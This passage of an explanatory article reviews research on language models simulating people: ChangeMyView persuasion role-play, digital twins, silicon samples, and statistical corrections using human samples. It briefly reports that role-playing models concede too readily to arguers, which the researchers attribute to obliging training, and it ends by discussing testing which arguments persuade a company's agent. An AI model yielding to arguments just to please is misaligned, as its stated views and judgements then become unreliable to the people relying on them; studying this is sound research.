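| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Reply uses bullet points or lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |

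Long replies with links worked better on both people and models. The clearest difference was that replies that introduced new vocabulary worked better on people but worse on models, which were more responsive to replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also conceded more often when the post used "I" and "my" heavily, which made no detectable difference to people.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models respond more to formatting than people do, but the two groups' odds ratios, 1.05 and 1.06, are nearly identical. Only the models' figure was statistically significant, and the researchers had eight times as many judgements from models as from people.

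The finding about emotion is also tentative. Purely emotional replies persuaded 41.7 percent of posters but 24.3 percent of the models on average. Only about 60 replies, or 1 percent, were purely emotional, so the 95 percent confidence interval for people runs from roughly 29 to 54 percent. Researchers could test the effects of emotion and novelty by rewriting the same argument in several ways, which would separate these features from whatever else made the original replies good.

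### Playing a poster and predicting one

Each model in this study played someone who had posted an opinion, which the model may never have shared. Its answers in that role don't necessarily show how an argument would affect the view it gives by default.

Chen and colleagues also told the models to act as outside observers and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight judged fewer replies persuasive in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80 percent of replies to about 20 percent, while its error rate rose only from 45.6 to 46.8 percent. People tend to show the opposite pattern, believing that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

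The researchers suggest that a model in the poster's role gives in to whoever is arguing with it because training encourages it to be obliging. They add that the poster's role puts the argument in the user's message. But the observer prompt also put it there, so the argument's position can't explain the difference. Being addressed as the person who should change their mind might still explain it.

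Another test on the same forum also found that a model predicted changes of view too rarely. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) had a model judge whether a reply had changed the poster's view, without telling it which forum the exchange came from. The model was right about 69.4 percent of the exchanges in which the poster's view stayed the same, but only 37.9 percent of those in which it changed, and 53.6 percent overall.

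### Digital twins

A model might do better with more information about the person. A *digital twin* is a model prompted with detailed information about one real individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, economic preferences and reasoning. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

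The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. They also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's on each outcome:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
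| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra information improved the correlation but barely affected accuracy. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

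Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers vary too little, and less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They rely on demographic stereotypes. They are more accurate for people who are well educated, well paid or politically moderate. They lean in particular directions, such as more trust in other people and less opposition to hiring algorithms. They are also too rational and well informed, and the twins tend to answer factual questions perfectly.

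The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. The twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only model (an average gap of 0.132 of the scale) than to real people's (0.252). But both sets of artificial answers came from GPT-4.1, and real people's answers include random variation that no model could predict, so some of the difference would appear even if the twins didn't stereotype anyone.

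The twins also showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stick with the preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic one.

People are hard to predict by any method, though. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' actual answers to each new question. Even when trained on 650 participants, its predictions for the others correlated less than 0.29 with their answers. The twins predicted as well as this model trained on about 180 participants, without being given anyone's answer to the new question.

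### The typical answer to each question

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) offers an explanation for why simulated people can look right as a group and wrong as individuals. Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 people from a European survey and asked 15 attitude questions. They also used the human data to estimate the typical answer for each profile. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer but only 0.28 with the answer of the person it was simulating. GPT-5-mini's correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

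Much of this drop is unavoidable. The profiles explained 19.2 percent of the variation in people's answers, so real answers correlate √0.192 ≈ 0.44 with the typical ones, and a model that always gave the typical answer would reach only 0.44. A model that correlates 0.59 with the typical answer and has no other information about the person should reach about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, close to what Gemini achieved.

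The models' answers depended too heavily on the profile. Profiles produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. A simulated person who values tradition will therefore express traditional opinions more reliably than a real one. Asking the model again doesn't fix this, because people with the same profile still differ from one another, and repeated runs produced only 12 percent as much variation. Someone who used these answers to compare traditional and less traditional voters could easily exaggerate the difference.

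A simulated sample can even have the right percentages on every question and still contain no realistic people. Suppose half the public wants both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants neither. If half the simulated people want only higher taxes and the rest want only more spending, the percentages are right, but nobody in the sample has a combination of views found in the public.

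Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem on two American surveys. For each real person, they found the simulated respondent whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They then divided the 95th percentile of the distances between these pairs by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the most similar other real person. A fresh human sample should give a ratio of about 1. On one of the surveys, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that picked every answer independently, using only the human percentages, scored better, at 1.16. Access to the human data gave that program an advantage, but it had no information about how one opinion relates to another. Some stronger models or fuller prompts matched or beat it, but none beat a program that also took account of how pairs of answers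 go together.

### Good at repeating themselves

Steffen Jahn and co-authors asked whether silicon samples at least give the same results when researchers repeat a study. According to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break's *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary on their research centre's blog, they ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They used three human samples and 21 silicon samples generated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

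When a model produced a batch of respondents from a single prompt, the samples passed 59 percent of the tests of consistency between waves. Building the respondents one after another raised this to 75 percent. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, reached 86 percent, close to the 87 percent for people.

Agreement with the human answers stayed below 50 percent in nearly every condition. A company that ran the two-stage survey twice would have got the same results both times and might have trusted them for that reason.

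### The case for simulation

Jacy Anthis and co-authors argued in 2025 that researchers can solve the main problems with simulated participants, and that they are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. Some of the strongest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and co-authors, who built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted people's answers to a general social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This measure is a fair way to allow for people's own inconsistency. For example, if people repeat 80 percent of their answers and the agents get 68 percent right, the score is 68 / 80 = 85 percent.

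*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two other encouraging results. Across 70 preregistered survey experiments, the correlation between the effects models predicted and the effects found in people was about 0.85. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects.

Later work makes the results for Park's agents look less impressive. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person. If nearly everyone rates honesty 6 and littering 2, a model that gives those two answers for everybody will correlate perfectly with each of them and reveal nothing about how people differ. The agents' accuracy score has a similar weakness unless researchers compare it with a generic persona's score. In Peng and colleagues' study,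 a generic persona was almost as accurate as the digital twins. As Kumagae and Kaneko note, Park and colleagues accept that agents can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across a sample.

In the replication of 156 experiments, models also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A model that supports nearly every hypothesis will support most of the correct ones, but that doesn't help a researcher pick them out. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 20 are right. If the simulation supports about 80 percent of the right ideas and 83 percent of the wrong ones, it will support about 16 right ideas and 66 wrong ones. About 20 percent of the supported ideas would be right, the same as before the simulation. Simulations probably do better than this example suggests, because both rates are the highest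 for any model and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

Training a model on human answers may work better than describing a person in a prompt. For *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained small additions to two open models on personality questionnaires from 15,775 people, so that the input is five trait scores instead of a written persona. On questions left out of training, the simulated answers grouped into the Big Five traits with a similarity to the human pattern of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Prompted personas scored roughly half that. The trained version also reproduced the known link between personality and grit without any training on grit. Milano and Marocco built the human correlations between the five traits into the simulation, so the grit result is more impressive than the match on the Big Five.

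### Validating first and simulating afterwards

Hullman and colleagues object to reasoning they call "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model matches people in some studies, then use the model alone in a related study where they have no human answers. This resembles the inheritance argument, except that it carries findings from AI over to people rather than from people to AI.

The match can carry over to new studies only if the model didn't learn the studies used for the check from its training data. Companies seldom publish the training data of their largest models, so researchers usually can't tell whether it did. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 comparisons between models and people found only one that tested models' predictions on new scenarios against people's predictions.

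The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose left-wing and right-wing people both give $20 to a charity on average, but a model predicts $22 for left-wing people and $18 for right-wing people. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall average is right, but its predictions show a $4 difference between the groups that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90 percent accurate led to 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

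To check this condition for a new study, researchers would need the human answers they hoped to avoid collecting. In eight leading social-science journals, papers that use language models as measuring instruments often rely on them for central results but validate them inconsistently and only to a limited extent.

### Correcting the model with a smaller human sample

The statistical alternative accepts that the model is wrong and measures by how much. Researchers collect model answers for a large sample and human answers for a smaller one, and have the model predict the answers of those same people. The simplest correction is

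corrected mean = model mean + average (human − model) difference in the paired sample

Suppose a city wants to know how much residents support a congestion charge, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model simulates 10,000 residents and gives an average of 62. The city then surveys 400 real residents, who average 48, while the model's predictions for those same 400 average 60. The real average is 12 points lower than the predicted one, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 12 = 50. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, because the paired sample measures the bias.

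The correction doesn't always make the estimate more precise. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 25, the 400 real answers alone give a standard error of 25 / √400 = 1.25. If the differences between residents' answers and the model's have a standard deviation of 20, the corrected estimate has a smaller standard error, about 1.0. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error rises to about 1.5, and the city would get a more precise estimate from the real answers alone.

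A refined version called *prediction-powered inference* avoids this by giving the model less weight when its predictions are poor. For an average, with an unlimited supply of model answers, *n* people are then worth

n / (1 − r²)

people, where *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. At the digital twins' average correlation of about 0.2, the city's 400 residents would be worth about 417. Even a correlation of 0.5 would only raise this to 533.

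Actual gains have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was as precise as one from a study of at most 11,275 people. A gain of this size may be worthwhile in a very large or expensive study, but in a small one, the people needed to estimate the correction may be enough to answer the question.

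The paired people must also represent the population of interest. If the city surveys only students, the correction will make the model's answers more like students'. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) makes the related argument that, in foreign-policy experiments, giving biased model responses some weight can improve an estimate from a small human sample if those responses contain some information about how people will react.

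### When the model is the one being studied

All these methods use a model to learn about people. A good match shows that the model can turn a description of someone into roughly the answers such a person would give. It doesn't show that the model gives those answers by default, since the same model can play a socialist in one run and a libertarian in the next. A poor match also doesn't show that a model is hard to persuade. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 measures how well it played the posters, and a model could be bad at that but easy to persuade on questions where it states its own view.

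Researchers could ask each model for its own view on the ChangeMyView topics, without assigning it a persona. They would keep the topics on which it agreed with the original poster, show it one of the replies, and ask again. As a control, they would repeat this with equally long replies about something else. If the replies that changed people's views also changed the model's, a company could use research on human persuasion to decide which arguments to test on its agent first. It would still have to run the tests, because the match might depend on something as simple as length. And without measurement invariance, a one-point shift in both wouldn't show that the model's and the people's attitudes had changed by the same amount.

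A mismatch would be just as useful to the company. In the role-playing study, models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people preferred replies that brought in something new. If models show the same preference when they aren't role-playing, a company that tests its agent only with arguments that work on people will miss some of the arguments most likely to work on the agent.
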